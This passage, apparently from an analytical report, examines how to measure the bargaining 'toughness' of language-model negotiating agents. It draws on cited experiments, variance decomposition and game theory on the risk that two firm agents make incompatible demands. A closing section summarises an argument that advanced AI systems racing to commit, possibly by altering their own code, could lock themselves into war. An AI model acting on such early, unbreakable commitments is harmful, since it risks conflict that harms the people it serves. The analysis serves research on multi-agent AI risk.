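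Each one-unit increase in agreeableness lowered a model's score, on a scale of 0 to 100, by 4.4 points for GPT-4o mini, 2.5 for Claude and 4.5 for Gemini. A principal who describes an agent as "agreeable" or "kind" in its prompt can therefore worsen its results. For people, the same increase raised the score by an estimated 0.7 points, but the 95% confidence interval, roughly −2.6 to 4.0, includes both zero and a drop as large as Claude's.

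Neuroticism, a tendency toward worry and strong negative emotions, was the trait that mattered for whether people accepted an offer. People higher in neuroticism were less likely to accept, and their partners were more likely to. Kwon and colleagues (2026) suggest that the partners may have been appeasing them. But only one side accepts in each deal, so when one side accepts less often, the other will usually accept more often. The partners' higher acceptance rate is therefore not separate evidence of appeasement.

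Kwon and colleagues also found that models made concessions earlier in the conversation than people and kept making them. People typically discussed the facts first and moved to proposals and concessions later. However, the published buyer prompt included an instruction to offer at least one compromise or concession with every rejection, so a model that followed it would concede early and often whatever its own tendencies were. Kwon and colleagues did not test other wordings, so the early concessions may reflect the prompt rather than a tendency to give way too easily.

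The measure also has limits. GPT-4o identified the concessions, and its labels were 81% accurate across all types of remark in a sample of 25 human conversations. The analysis counted how often a negotiator made a conceding remark, not how much it gave up, so an agent that made five trivial concessions could appear more willing to concede than one that conceded the refund in a single sentence.

### Whether a style score predicts concessions

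The two dispute studies wrote personalities into the prompts instead of measuring them with a questionnaire. They show that a personality description can change how a model behaves, but not that a model's questionnaire score predicts its behaviour. No published study appears to have compared a model's conflict-style score with the concessions the same model makes. Even in people, self-reported styles don't reliably predict behaviour. They did in business negotiation simulations in Canada but not in China.

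A convincing test would need many models. If the true correlation between the competing score and the share conceded were −0.5, and both measures were perfectly reliable, about 29 models would give an 80% chance of detecting it. Real measures are noisier, and the Thomas-Kilmann scores had an average retest correlation of 0.64 in Kilmann and Thomas' sample. If a model's scores were equally reliable and the bargaining measure had a reliability of 0.8, the observed correlation would shrink to about −0.36, and the same chance of detection would require about 59 models. Several versions from one developer may behave alike, so they would add less information than as many unrelated models.

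The evaluator needs to know whether a questionnaire score predicts differences between models that have the same instructions. Testing one model with many personalities can't show this. When a prompt describes the agent as competitive, its competing score and its opening demands will probably both rise, but only because both follow the prompt.

The score also has to predict behavior better than an equally quick test. Asking an agent for its first offer on the house takes no longer than asking it one question about its style, and it produces an actual opening demand. A questionnaire would be worth adding only if it improved predictions for situations the evaluator had not tested. How well it could do so depends on whether agents that are firm in one task are also firm in others, which a variance decomposition can measure.

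Questionnaires are more useful for finding out what a principal wants. The Program on Negotiation's *Conflict Styles and Bargaining Styles* recommends that people use style models to understand their own tendencies, and notes that no style is right for every situation. A homeowner selling to a neighbour may care more about staying on good terms than about an extra $2,000, while one selling to a property company may not.

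Forced choices suit this purpose because the agent needs to know which goal the principal would put ahead of another. The agent still needs a walk-away point, because it cannot infer from a preference for accommodating whether $226,000 is acceptable. It should also check the preference again before a new negotiation, because people's answers change over time and a principal may want different styles with different counterparts.

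To test whether the agent acts on the answers, an evaluator can run the same negotiations with and without them. If a homeowner prefers accommodating, the agent should make lower opening demands or larger concessions than it does without the answers, while still respecting the walk-away point.

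## Testing whether toughness is a stable trait of a model

Calling a model "tough" implies that if it gets better terms than another model in one bargaining test, it will also do so in the next. The ranking of models therefore has to hold when an evaluator repeats the test, rewords the prompt, swaps the buyer and seller roles, raises the stakes, or changes the language, counterparts or game.

Toughness can be a stable trait even if models change their demands with the situation, as long as their ranking by toughness stays the same. For example, two seller agents may both lower their demands after losing their only other buyer, but their ranking is unchanged if the firmer one still asks for more.

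A finding about one version of a model also may not hold for its successors or for the developer's other models. Even if one version bargains consistently, the next can bargain differently because it was trained differently. Evaluators should repeat the test after each update and record the date as well as the exact version, since some model names don't refer to a fixed version.

### Four sources of variation

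A variance decomposition shows how much of the variation in results comes from the model. Several models each negotiate many times in the same set of situations, where a situation is a particular combination of role, counterpart, stakes, language and game. Each result, such as an agent's share of the surplus, is then a sum:

share = overall average + model + situation + model × situation + residual

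The model term is how far a model is above or below average across all situations, and trait claims are about this term. The situation term is how much a situation raises or lowers every model's share. The model × situation interaction is large when different models do well in different situations. The residual is the variation between repeated runs of one model in one situation. The variances below are invented, and the last column gives the matching standard deviations for the house with its $10,000 surplus.

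| Source | Variance | Share of total | Typical size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.004 | 10% | $632 |
| Situation | 0.010 | 25% | $1,000 |
| Model × situation | 0.006 | 15% | $775 |
| Residual | 0.020 | 50% | $1,414 |

The model explains only 10% of the variation in single results, yet averages can still rank models fairly dependably. If each model's score is its average over 5 situations with 20 runs in each, the reliability of the scores is

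model / (model + interaction/5 + residual/100) = 0.004 / (0.004 + 0.0012 + 0.0002) = 0.74

Reliability is the share of the variation between the models' scores that comes from lasting differences between the models. The situation term doesn't contribute to this variation because every model faces the same 5 situations. Averaging divides the interaction variance by 5 and the residual variance by 100, but doesn't change the model variance.

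The 10% applies to one negotiation and the 0.74 to an average of 100, so they are consistent. If all the terms follow normal distributions, comparing two models on one negotiation each in the same situation ranks them correctly 62% of the time, and comparing their 100-run averages ranks them correctly 83% of the time. Picking the firmer model therefore gains little for a homeowner who sells one house but could gain a lot for a company that makes thousands of deals.

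Testing models in several situations measures their toughness more reliably than repeating one test many times. Scores from 100 runs in a single situation would correlate at 0.98 with scores from another 100 runs in that situation, but at only 0.39 with scores from a different one. Spreading the same 100 runs over 20 situations raises the reliability to 0.89. If each model faces its own 5 situations, as when comparing results from separate papers, the situations' average effects on scores no longer cancel out, and reliability falls to 0.54.

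An evaluator can estimate reliability from a standard analysis of variance as 1 − (interaction mean square / model mean square). In the example, the mean squares are 0.14 and 0.54, which again gives 0.74. The estimate is imprecise when there are few models; with nine, the 95% interval around 0.74 runs from about 0.32 to 0.93.

### How consistent people are

People differ consistently in how well they bargain. In *Are Some Negotiators Better Than Others?*, Elfenbein, Curhan and colleagues (2008) followed people through several negotiations and separated each person's influence on the result from the other party's. Individual differences explained 46% of the variation in objective results and 19% in how people felt about them. Few of the measured personality traits predicted who would do well, so even a stable difference in results can be hard to detect with a questionnaire.

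The 46% is not directly comparable with the 10% in the invented example, because the people all did one kind of exercise, and a talent for that exercise would count as a stable individual difference. If the invented example is also limited to a single situation, the calculation combines the model and interaction terms and gives 33% instead of 10%.

### Nine models in a supply negotiation

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* provides the most useful evidence on whether models have bargaining traits. Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations with nine models (a flagship, a mid-tier and a baseline model from each of OpenAI, Google and Alibaba). A seller who pays $30 to make each unit negotiates with a buyer who resells units at $60. Only the buyer knows whether demand is high (about 80 units) or low (about 40). They take turns making offers for up to ten rounds. Each offer specifies a quantity and a total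 payment, and both sides get nothing if they fail to agree.

The prompts also told both agents each side's discount factor. Liang and Xu compared the results with a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which each side does the best it can given its beliefs and updates those beliefs from the other's offers. They took the equilibrium from published theory for negotiations the seller opened and derived their own for those the buyer opened.

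In self-play, the agents reached a deal 98.9% of the time and achieved 95.4% of the best possible joint value. Because so few negotiations failed, differences in firmness could appear only in how the agents divided the surplus and how long they took.

Some of the differences between models came from skill. At least one side lost money in 19.2% of the baseline models' deals, compared with 0.6% for mid-tier models and none for flagships. Among the baseline models, the rate was 36.2% for GPT-4o-mini, 20.0% for Qwen2.5-14B and 2.9% for Gemini-2.5-Flash, the only one of the three that reasons before answering. In 79% of the losing deals, the buyer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn from reselling. A weak model's low share as a buyer may therefore come from bad arithmetic rather than a willingness to concede.

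In self-play, the buyer's average share of the surplus was 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's Qwen models. The table gives this share for each model in the main experiment and in three variations.

| Model | Main experiment | No messages, only offers | Both discount factors 0.9 | No discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 37.9% | 40.5% | 39.3% | 38.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 41.9% | 51.3% | 35.9% | 37.5% |
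| GPT-4o-mini | 39.8% | 64.1% | 20.1% | 45.2% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 53.9% | 50.2% | 56.0% | 54.8% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 51.4% | 45.9% | 51.8% | 52.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 44.3% | 41.7% | 45.2% | 38.6% |
| Qwen3-Max | 91.4% | 91.0% | 90.4% | 91.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.8% | 60.2% | 64.4% | 71.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 52.7% | 50.0% | 55.6% | 55.1% |

A provider's average can hide large differences between its models. In the main experiment, OpenAI's three models were within 4 points of each other, but Alibaba's ranged from 53% to 91%. Qwen2.5-14B was closer to Google's flagship than to either of the other Qwen models.

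### How much patience explains

Liang and Xu call announced patience the strongest single driver of the split because it accounts for 90% of the variation in the buyer's share that their design explains. But the design's four features (patience, capability tier, the buyer's demand and who opened) explain only 15.4% of the total variation, and patience alone explains 13.8%. The unexplained 84.6% includes everything the four features leave out, such as which provider made the model.

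A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that the choice of model affected the buyer's share more than the patience setting did. The nine models' average buyer shares have about twice the variance of the averages for the four patience settings.

The experimenter sets each agent's patience in the prompt, so patience is also part of the situation rather than a trait of the model. Buyers took more of the surplus when they were more patient than the seller, but the difference was smaller than it would be in equilibrium. When the buyer's discount factor was 0.4 and the seller's was 0.9, the buyer took 40% of the surplus on average, compared with 13% in equilibrium. With the discount factors reversed, the buyer took 71%, compared with 91% in equilibrium.

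### Toughness or a buyer-side bias

Self-play can't show whether Qwen3-Max's 91.4% buyer's share comes from firm buyers or soft sellers. Liang and Xu also paired the three flagship models with one another in both roles. They ran 240 negotiations for each arrangement, and all of them ended in a deal. The table below shows the buyer's share in these pairings and in self-play.

| Buyer | GPT-5.2 sells | Gemini-3-Pro sells | Qwen3-Max sells | Buyer's average |
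|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 37.9% | 43.0% | 66.4% | 49.1% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 54.3% | 53.9% | 79.0% | 62.4% |
| Qwen3-Max | 59.1% | 61.2% | 91.4% | 70.6% |
| Seller's own average share | 49.6% | 47.3% | 21.1% | |

As a buyer, Qwen3-Max took a larger share from every seller than any other model did, but as a seller it kept the smallest share against every buyer. The 91.4% share its buyer took in self-play is therefore better evidence of a buyer-side bias than of toughness. GPT-5.2 had no such bias, averaging about 49% in both roles.

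Having each pair of models swap roles measures toughness more directly, because any general advantage to buyers cancels out. Gemini-3-Pro took 54.3% when it bought from GPT-5.2 and 57.0% when it sold to it, so its average share was 11.3 points larger than GPT-5.2's. Against Qwen3-Max, Gemini-3-Pro's average share was 17.8 points larger and GPT-5.2's was 7.3 points larger. By this measure, Gemini-3-Pro is the toughest of the three and Qwen3-Max the softest, even though Qwen3-Max is the toughest buyer.

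Liang and Xu describe Gemini-3-Pro as the strongest buyer in these pairings, with an average of 66.7% compared with 60.2% for Qwen3-Max. But the averages exclude self-play, so they cover different opponents, and only Gemini-3-Pro's includes results against Qwen3-Max, the softest seller. When both models bought from GPT-5.2, Qwen3-Max did better by about 5 points.

The table suggests that each of these three flagship models can be described in this game by two numbers, one for how firm it is as a buyer and one for how firm it is as a seller. One number per model is not enough. Adding the buyer's number to the seller's reproduces all nine results to within 3 points, which is about as close as one could expect from 240 negotiations each. There is therefore little sign that particular pairs of models have special effects on each other, although the paper also concludes that bargaining power depends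 on the pairing rather than on the model.

A model can get better deals in one role than in the other for reasons unrelated to its willingness to concede. As a seller, Qwen3-Max tended to answer offers with prices slightly above its costs. An agent that treats such prices as normal will bid low as a buyer and sell cheaply as a seller. An evaluator could test this explanation by changing the seller's cost while keeping the total surplus the same. If the agreed price stays a fixed amount above cost, the agent is following a pricing habit.

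Among OpenAI's models, the larger one did better in both roles. GPT-5.2 took 64.8% when selling to GPT-5-mini and 52.3% when buying from it. It also held out longer as a seller, with deals taking 2.46 rounds on average, compared with 2.03 when GPT-5-mini sold. This looks more like toughness, although better calculation could also have helped GPT-5.2.

Even a general tendency for models to do better as buyers may depend on the game. All three flagships took a larger share as buyers than as sellers when they faced another provider's model, but in TERMS-Bench, 12 of 13 models took a larger share per deal as sellers.

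### Changing the messages, the prompt and the stakes

The variations in the nine-model table test whether the ranking holds under other changes. Removing all mention of discounting changed the ranking least. The rank correlation with the runs in which both discount factors were 0.9 was 0.87, where 1 means an identical order. Of the experiment's variations, this one is the closest to rewording the prompt, although it also changed the agents' stated payoffs. The average negotiation lengthened from 3.4 rounds to 4.0.

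Removing the messages changed the ranking more, with a rank correlation of only 0.48. Most of the change came from GPT-4o-mini, which went from the second-lowest buyer share to the second-highest. Among the other eight models, the correlation is 0.76. When agents can exchange only offers, the provider averages from Liang and Xu's table are 67% for Alibaba, 52% for OpenAI and 46% for Google. Alibaba's Qwen still comes first, but OpenAI and Google have changed places, although Liang and Xu write that the order of the providers persists.

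They also tested OpenAI's models with a retail price of $120 instead of $60, which tripled the margin on each unit. The buyer's share, averaged across the three models, rose from 39.9% to 52.7%. It rose from 39.8% to 67.1% for GPT-4o-mini and from 41.9% to 50.4% for GPT-5-mini, but GPT-5.2's increase, from 37.9% to 40.7%, could be chance. Because each model bargained against itself, these shares again measure role bias rather than toughness, and the bias of the two weaker models depended on the numbers in the task.

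Changing the retail price did not isolate the effect of stakes, because the seller's cost stayed at $30. Suppose a seller always charges $45. The buyer gets half of the $30 margin when the retail price is $60, but 83% of the $90 margin when it is $120, even though the seller behaves the same way. Multiplying every amount by three would raise the stakes without this effect.

A model's position can be stable because the model doesn't respond to the situation. In another experiment, the seller's prompt gave a 30%, 50% or 70% chance that demand was high. A seller who expects high demand should ask for more. As that chance rose, the buyer's share fell from 31% to 19% for Google's models and from 28% to 20% for OpenAI's. For the Qwen models, the buyer's share was 73%, 68% and 71%, with no clear trend.

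Results from another game agree less well. As a buyer, GPT-4o-mini took less than half the surplus in the main supply negotiations, but in Shah and colleagues' house sales it typically took all of it, whichever side had more power. The target price in the house-sale prompt may explain much of the difference.

### When only the language changes

Researchers can change the language of a negotiation without changing its economics, so language is a useful test of whether toughness is a stable trait. If a language makes every model softer by the same amount, the effect belongs to the situation term and the ranking of models does not change. The ranking can change only when models respond to the language differently.

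In *Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation*, two copies of Gemini 3.6 Flash bargained over the same 12 online listings in English and Korean. They reached a deal in 52.5% of the English negotiations and 77.3% of the Korean ones. For comparison, telling the seller it urgently needed cash raised the deal rate by 29.9 points. The effect of language depended on the buyer's instructions.

| Buyer's persona | Deals in English | Deals in Korean |
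|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| None | 25.0% | 73.6% |
| Headstrong | 34.0% | 59.7% |

Headstrong buyers made fewer deals than buyers without a persona in Korean, as one would expect, but more in English. A principal who tested the two prompts only in English would therefore wrongly expect the headstrong prompt to cause fewer impasses in Korean.

The experiment translated the instructions along with the conversation, so "headstrong" may be a weaker word in one language. This difference in wording cannot explain the gap for buyers without a persona, which was the largest of the three. Some of that gap may come from how the model interpreted its task. When the seller was in no hurry, English-speaking buyers without a persona failed to reach a deal in 32 of 36 negotiations. In 28 of those 32, the buyer walked away, typically after treating its target price as a hard limit.

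A repeat with Qwen3.7 Flash also produced more deals in Korean, but the increase was 13.9 points instead of 24.8. The 95% interval for Qwen's increase runs from 0 to 28.7 points, so it is unclear whether the two models respond differently. The buyer and seller always spoke the same language, so the experiment can't show which of them changed more.

Sinha, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested more languages and games, with older models, in *The Language of Bargaining*. They paired GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two small Claude models with one another in 4,320 games. Apart from an English baseline, each prompt told the agents to bargain only in Hindi, Punjabi or Gujarati, but the rest of the instructions stayed in English.

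In the ultimatum game, one agent proposes how to divide 100 units, and both get nothing if the other refuses. First offers averaged 43.3 units in English and 43.2 in Gujarati, but the acceptance rate was 93.1% in English and 84.4% in Gujarati, so the agents receiving the offers seem to have been firmer in Gujarati. In Punjabi, proposers offered less, with first offers averaging 38.0 units, and the acceptance rate was 86.7%. First offers were also lowest in Punjabi under three rewordings of the language instruction, including one written in the language itself.

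The same languages had no clear effect on the split in a price negotiation. Out of a surplus of 20, sellers gained an average of 7.1 in English and between 7.9 and 8.2 in the other languages, and these differences could be due to chance. Firmer bargaining in one game and language does not justify expecting the same in another game.

The ranking of models as sellers partly held across languages. GPT-4o gained the most in every language, although its gain fell from 19.1–20.0 in English to 13.3–16.5 in Gujarati. GPT-3.5 gained less than 1 in English and lost up to 2.0 in Gujarati.

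Sinha and colleagues also describe GPT-3.5 as an extremely successful buyer, but they may have misread their results. In Gujarati, they report that it gained 20.4 to 22.0 as a buyer and lost 0.4 to 2.0 as a seller. At both ends of these ranges, the gain minus the loss is exactly 20, which is the surplus, so the buyer's gains are probably those of the models that bought from GPT-3.5. If so, the figures confirm that GPT-3.5 was a soft seller but are not evidence of how it buys.

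### The person who writes the prompt

Most tests give every model a prompt written by one experimenter, but in practice each principal writes their own. Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), in *Agentic Interactions*, kept the model the same and varied the people who wrote the prompts. According to Liang and Xu, the differences between those people carried over into the results and were amplified. Liang and Xu also cite an open competition in which 286 people wrote prompts for negotiating agents. Across its 182,812 negotiations, the strategy in the prompt was a central influence on the outcome.

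The variance decomposition can use prompt writers in place of situations. Suppose the variance is 0.010 between writers and 0.004 between models, as in the invented table. Moving from an average writer to one a standard deviation better then gains 10% of the surplus, or $1,000 in the house example. The same step between models gains 6.3%, or $632.

The ranking of models can also depend on who writes the prompt, because some models follow instructions about firmness more closely than others. A model might rank as the toughest when one person tells it to "hold firm" and as average when another tells it to "get a good price". To measure this interaction between model and writer, an evaluator could collect prompts from 20 people who would use the agent and run every prompt on every model. With a single expert prompt, the evaluator couldn't separate a model's general toughness from its response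 to that particular prompt.

### What a fair claim would say

A fair claim about toughness includes the exact version tested, the game, the roles, the counterparts, the language and the source of the prompts. For the flagships that Liang and Xu tested, it might read: "In one supply-contract game in English, Gemini-3-Pro took a larger share than GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max when each pair played both roles. Qwen3-Max was the firmest buyer and the softest seller." Newer versions have replaced these models, so the results may not hold for the same companies' current models. Calling Alibaba's models soft would be wrong when they act as buyers, and it would generalize from one model's results as a seller to the whole family.

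The claim should also give the reliability of the ranking and the size of the difference. Suppose a model in the invented test takes 10 percentage points more of the surplus than the average model. With a reliability of 0.74, the best estimate of its lead in new situations of the same kind is 7.4 points, or $740 in the house example. If the principal's agent will work in only one situation, such as selling used cars in Korean, a test in that situation is more useful than the general ranking, because the interaction between model and situation in the invented test is larger than the difference between models.

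## Estimating the risk that two firm agents make incompatible demands

Two firm agents may together demand more than there is to divide, and in the Nash demand game both then get nothing. How often this happens depends on how demands vary and on which agents are paired, neither of which can be learned from average demands.

### Why average demands are not enough

Suppose a large group of agents plays the Nash demand game in pairs, with 100 units to divide. The average demand is 50 in all four of these cases.

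| Demands | Pairs that clash | Pairs that leave 20 units unclaimed |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone demands 50 | 0% | 0% |
| Half demand 40 and half 60, paired at random | 25% | 25% |
| The same, but each agent meets a copy that chooses alike | 50% | 50% |
| Sellers demand 60 and buyers 40 | 0% | 0% |

With random pairing, the chance that both agents demand 60 is ½ × ½, or a quarter. Copies that choose alike either both demand 60 or both demand 40, so half the pairs clash. More generally, if a share q of agents demands 60 and the correlation between the two demands in a pair is r, then

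P(clash) = q² + r·q(1 − q)

The last row has a correlation of −1. A shared bias toward one role works like a convention, because both agents expect the same role to get more. This may be why the negotiations in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* almost never failed, even though copies of Qwen3-Max divided the surplus about 91 to 9.

Different models can also make correlated demands, for example if both raise them after reading the same list of recent house prices. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists correlated failures among similar agents as a risk. In this case, correlation matters more than firmness. If a third of agents demand 60, 11% of random pairs clash, compared with 33% of pairs made up of copies that choose alike.

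### The mix at which both demands pay equally

If principals switch to whichever agent earns more, the mix of demands should settle where both earn the same. An agent that demands 40 always gets 40, because its demand fits with either 40 or 60. An agent that demands 60 gets it only when the other side demands 40, so it earns 60(1 − q) on average. Setting the two equal gives

60(1 − q) = 40, so q = 1/3

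At this balance point, a third of agents demand 60 and a ninth of pairs clash. No agent could do better with another demand. Demanding 50, for instance, succeeds only against the two thirds who demand 40, so it earns 33 on average.

Everyone earns 40, although an even split would give everyone 50. The average pair therefore loses 20 units, 11 from clashes and 9 from pairs in which both agents demand 40.

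The risk rises quickly as the demands become more unequal. If the high demand is H and the low demand is 100 − H, the same reasoning gives q = (2H − 100)/H.

| High and low demand | Agents making the high demand | Pairs that clash | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and 40 | 33% | 11% | 40 |
| 70 and 30 | 57% | 33% | 30 |
| 80 and 20 | 75% | 56% | 20 |

These figures assume independent demands, random pairing and only two possible demands. They also depend on what happens when two soft agents meet. In the earlier example of firm and flexible agents, two flexible agents split the surplus evenly instead of leaving part of it unclaimed. The balance point there was 40% firm agents, so 16% of pairs would clash rather than 33%. A real market may not be at its balance point, especially soon after a new model appears, but the calculation still shows that competition among principals need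 not eliminate clashes.

### Calculating the risk from final demands

Real agents make many different demands and lower them as they bargain. The relevant quantity is therefore the final demand, the smallest share an agent would settle for by the end. If A and B are the final demands of two agents, the chance of a clash is

P(A + B > total) = sum over all a of P(A = a) × P(B > total − a)

Here are two invented agents dividing the $10,000 surplus from the house sale.

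| Final demand | Seller agent | Buyer agent | Chance that the buyer's demand doesn't fit the seller's |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4,000 | 20% | 50% | 0% |
| $5,000 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| $6,000 | 30% | 20% | 50% |

The chance of a clash is 0.2 × 0% + 0.5 × 20% + 0.3 × 50% = 25%. The average demands of $5,100 and $4,700 together fit within the surplus.

Completed deals are a poor way to estimate final demands. A seller who accepts $5,000 might have taken $4,500, so we know only that its final demand is at most $5,000. The earlier acceptance test with random final offers is better. Its threshold estimates the typical final demand, and repeating the test across many houses and prompts shows how much that demand varies.

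With 100 final demands from each agent, the estimate of 25% has a 95% interval of about 18% to 32%. Running 100 negotiations between the two agents would be about as precise, but calculating the risk from their final demands saves work when there are many agents. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and ten sets of final demands are enough to estimate the risk for every pair.

If the seller and buyer both demand more for some houses than for others, an evaluator should calculate the risk separately for each kind of house and then average the results. Pooling the houses first would treat the two demands as independent and understate the risk.

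### Testing firm agents against each other

Agents may concede more or less to each other than to a script, so the calculated risk needs to be checked in cross-play. An evaluator can use results against scripts to choose one soft and one firm agent for each role, then run all four pairings. The following impasse rates are invented for illustration.

| | Soft buyer | Firm buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Soft seller | 2% | 6% |
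| Firm seller | 6% | 30% |

Making one side firm adds 4 points. If the two effects simply added up, two firm agents would reach an impasse 10% of the time. The observed rate is 30%, so the combination accounts for an extra 20 points. This interaction is

(firm–firm) − (firm–soft) − (soft–firm) + (soft–soft)

Theories differ on whether the effects of the two agents' firmness should interact. In the demand game, a demand of 60 causes breakdown if the other side also demands 60 but not if it demands 40, so the risk depends entirely on the combination of demands. Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, instead assumes that greater toughness always adds some risk of breakdown, whatever the other side does. In his model, two players in equal positions choose the same toughness and split the surplus evenly.

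Two sides can split the gains evenly when they agree and still fail to agree often. In a simple example, each side chooses a toughness level, the chance of breakdown is the sum of the two levels, and each side's share is proportional to its own level. Both sides then choose 0.25, and half of all negotiations fail. Because the two levels add, the test would show no interaction despite the high risk. The impasse rate of each pairing therefore matters as well as the interaction.

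With 200 negotiations per pairing, the 20-point interaction has a margin of error of about 8 points. Detecting a 5-point interaction with 80% power would take about 815 negotiations per pairing. A standard logistic regression multiplies odds, so with no interaction it would predict a 17% impasse rate for two firm agents, instead of the 10% predicted by adding percentage points. Percentage points are easier to interpret because each extra point is one more lost deal per 100 negotiations. Time-outs belong in a separate count, as before.

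No published experiment appears to have tested language models for this interaction. In cross-play, the supply negotiations between three flagship models all ended in a deal, so there were no impasses to attribute to firmness.

### Commitments that collide

Capable agents may clash even though each would rather accept less than get nothing. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) explains why a bargainer may choose to make backing down impossible. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows it. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party to forfeit $5,000 if the price exceeds $16,000. Paying $17,000 would now cost the buyer $22,000, so the seller's only choices are $16,000 or no sale.

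The tactic works if the seller learns of the bet before making a similar commitment. Schelling then supposes that the two sides bargain by letter, and that a demand becomes binding as soon as its author signs it. Each may sign before the other's letter arrives, leaving both bound to incompatible demands. This happens because each side commits without knowing whether the other already has, even though neither has misjudged the value of the house or misread a message.

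A principal might give an AI agent a fixed limit and no way to ask for a new one, as in another of Schelling's examples, where an agent's board has authorised $16,000 and cannot meet again for months. If two principals do this independently, their agents can make incompatible demands even though both principals would have approved a compromise.

Crawford (1982), in *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining*, analysed bargaining in which attempts to commit may fail. Suppose each of two agents can try to commit to demanding $7,000 of the $10,000 surplus, and each attempt has a 30% chance of success. If only one succeeds, the other agent accepts $3,000. If neither succeeds, they split the surplus evenly, and if both succeed, they get nothing.

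| | Other side attempts | Other side doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt to commit | $4,550 | $5,600 |
| Don't attempt | $4,400 | $5,000 |

Attempting to commit earns an agent more whatever the other side does, so two rational agents both try. Both succeed 9% of the time, and each earns $4,550 on average instead of the $5,000 it would earn if neither tried. With these payoffs, attempting is always the better choice when the chance of success is below 40%. If attempts always succeeded, an agent that expected the other to commit would do better to hold back and get $3,000 instead of nothing. Unreliable commitments can therefore leave both sides worse off, because each attempt seems safe enough to make.

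### Stubbornness and private limits

Bargainers can also clash without binding themselves to a demand, if each tries to pass for someone who never gives in. *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) assumes a small chance that each side is stubborn and will always insist on a fixed share. A flexible bargainer then has a reason to imitate a stubborn one, because the longer it holds out, the more likely it seems to be stubborn.

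Suppose two agents are dividing a $10,000 surplus, each demands $6,000, and each round of delay reduces the value of any deal by 5%. Giving in is worth $4,000, so waiting one more round costs about $200. If the other agent gives in, waiting gains $2,000. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if the other agent has at least a 10% chance of giving in that round. In equilibrium, flexible agents give in just often enough to keep that chance at about 10%. The standoff lasts about five rounds on average, and delay uses up about a fifth of the surplus.

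If 5% of agents are truly stubborn, both sides are stubborn in only one negotiation in 400. So most of the loss comes from delay rather than permanent impasse, and an evaluator who measured only the impasse rate would miss that loss.

Private limits can prevent deals even when neither side pretends to be stubborn. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, studied a buyer and seller who have independent private limits and cannot be sure that any price is acceptable to both. They proved that no voluntary procedure can guarantee a deal whenever one is possible, unless an outsider subsidises it. Each side gains by claiming to need a better price than it does, and some of these claims leave no room for a deal that both sides would have accepted.

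For example, suppose the buyer's and seller's limits are each equally likely to be anywhere from $220,000 to $240,000. Even under the best possible procedure, a sale happens only when the buyer's limit is at least $5,000 above the seller's. About 44% of possible sales fail, but these are the least valuable ones, so only 16% of the potential gain is lost. A buyer with a limit of $235,000 and a seller with a limit of $225,000 would make a deal. If the seller's limit were $231,000, they would not, and would lose a joint gain of $4,000.

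More capable agents cannot avoid this result by calculating better, because it already assumes ideal strategies. Verifiable information, such as a bank letter or an audited cost, could help if the agents have a reason to reveal it.

### Different standards of fairness

Two agents may both be willing to accept a fair division but disagree about what is fair. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a game in which two players each choose option B or option S. If both choose B, one gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both choose S, each gets 2. If they choose differently, both get nothing.

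An agent that maximises the total payoff prefers B, because 5 is more than 4. An agent that maximises the worse-off player's payoff prefers S. An agent that maximises the product of the two payoffs prefers a coin toss between B and S, which gives average payoffs of 3 and 1.5 and a product of 4.5, compared with 4 for either option alone. All three standards are impartial, because none depends on which player is which, but agents that follow different standards can end up with nothing.

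Stastny and colleagues trained small reinforcement-learning agents on games with one obvious way to cooperate, such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and on bargaining games like the one above. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents trained separately usually cooperated with each other. In the bargaining games, separately trained agents with the same standard of fairness did slightly worse than agents trained together, and those with different standards did much worse.

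One training method, which did not specify a standard, led agents to different efficient outcomes in different runs. Agents trained together did well with each other, but agents from different runs often failed when paired, a problem that self-play would have missed. A company that tests a negotiating agent only against copies of itself could likewise mistakenly conclude that the agent always reaches a fair deal.

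Letting agents switch between several standards helped, and in the option game coordination then failed only when the two agents had no standard in common. But an agent that would accept either standard ends up with whichever one its inflexible counterpart insists on, so this flexibility also makes it easier to exploit. The experiments used simple agents that knew each other's payoffs, so they show how such failures can arise but not how often language models would fail.

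### Races to commit first

If the agent that commits first gets its way, each agent has a reason to commit early, before it has learned much about the other side. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that this pressure could lead advanced AI systems into disastrous conflicts. His argument concerns agents that choose only by expected consequences. Such an agent gives in to a credible commitment because resisting would leave it worse off, so others gain by committing first.

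In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each commit early on to punishing anyone who demands more than a fair share. One defines fairness by Nash's bargaining solution and the other by a different solution from the same literature. When they meet years later, each sees the other's demand as bullying, and their commitments lock them into a war. Each rule was a sensible defence on its own, but the systems went to war because they committed before learning which rule the other would follow.

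One objection is that any agent clever enough to be dangerous would foresee this. Kokotajlo replies that waiting to think is a disadvantage in a race, so agents may commit while they still understand little. He also expects AI systems to find commitment easier than people do, because they could alter their own code. He says the stakes justify more work on preventing such conflicts, but doesn't claim that conflict is the likely outcome.

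Another objection is that the receiving agent need not give in. Suppose it considers $5,000 fair and faces a committed demand for $6,000. If it accepts with a probability just below 5/6, the demand earns slightly less than $5,000 on average, so the other agent gains nothing by racing to commit. The same rule works for a demand of $9,000 if the receiving agent accepts just under 5/9 of the time.

This policy deters only agents that know about it in advance, and it can block deals when the two sides have different standards of fairness. If one side sincerely believes it deserves $6,000, about a sixth of its negotiations with an agent using this policy will fail, even though neither is trying to exploit the other. An agent that refuses at random therefore still needs a good idea of what its counterparts consider fair.

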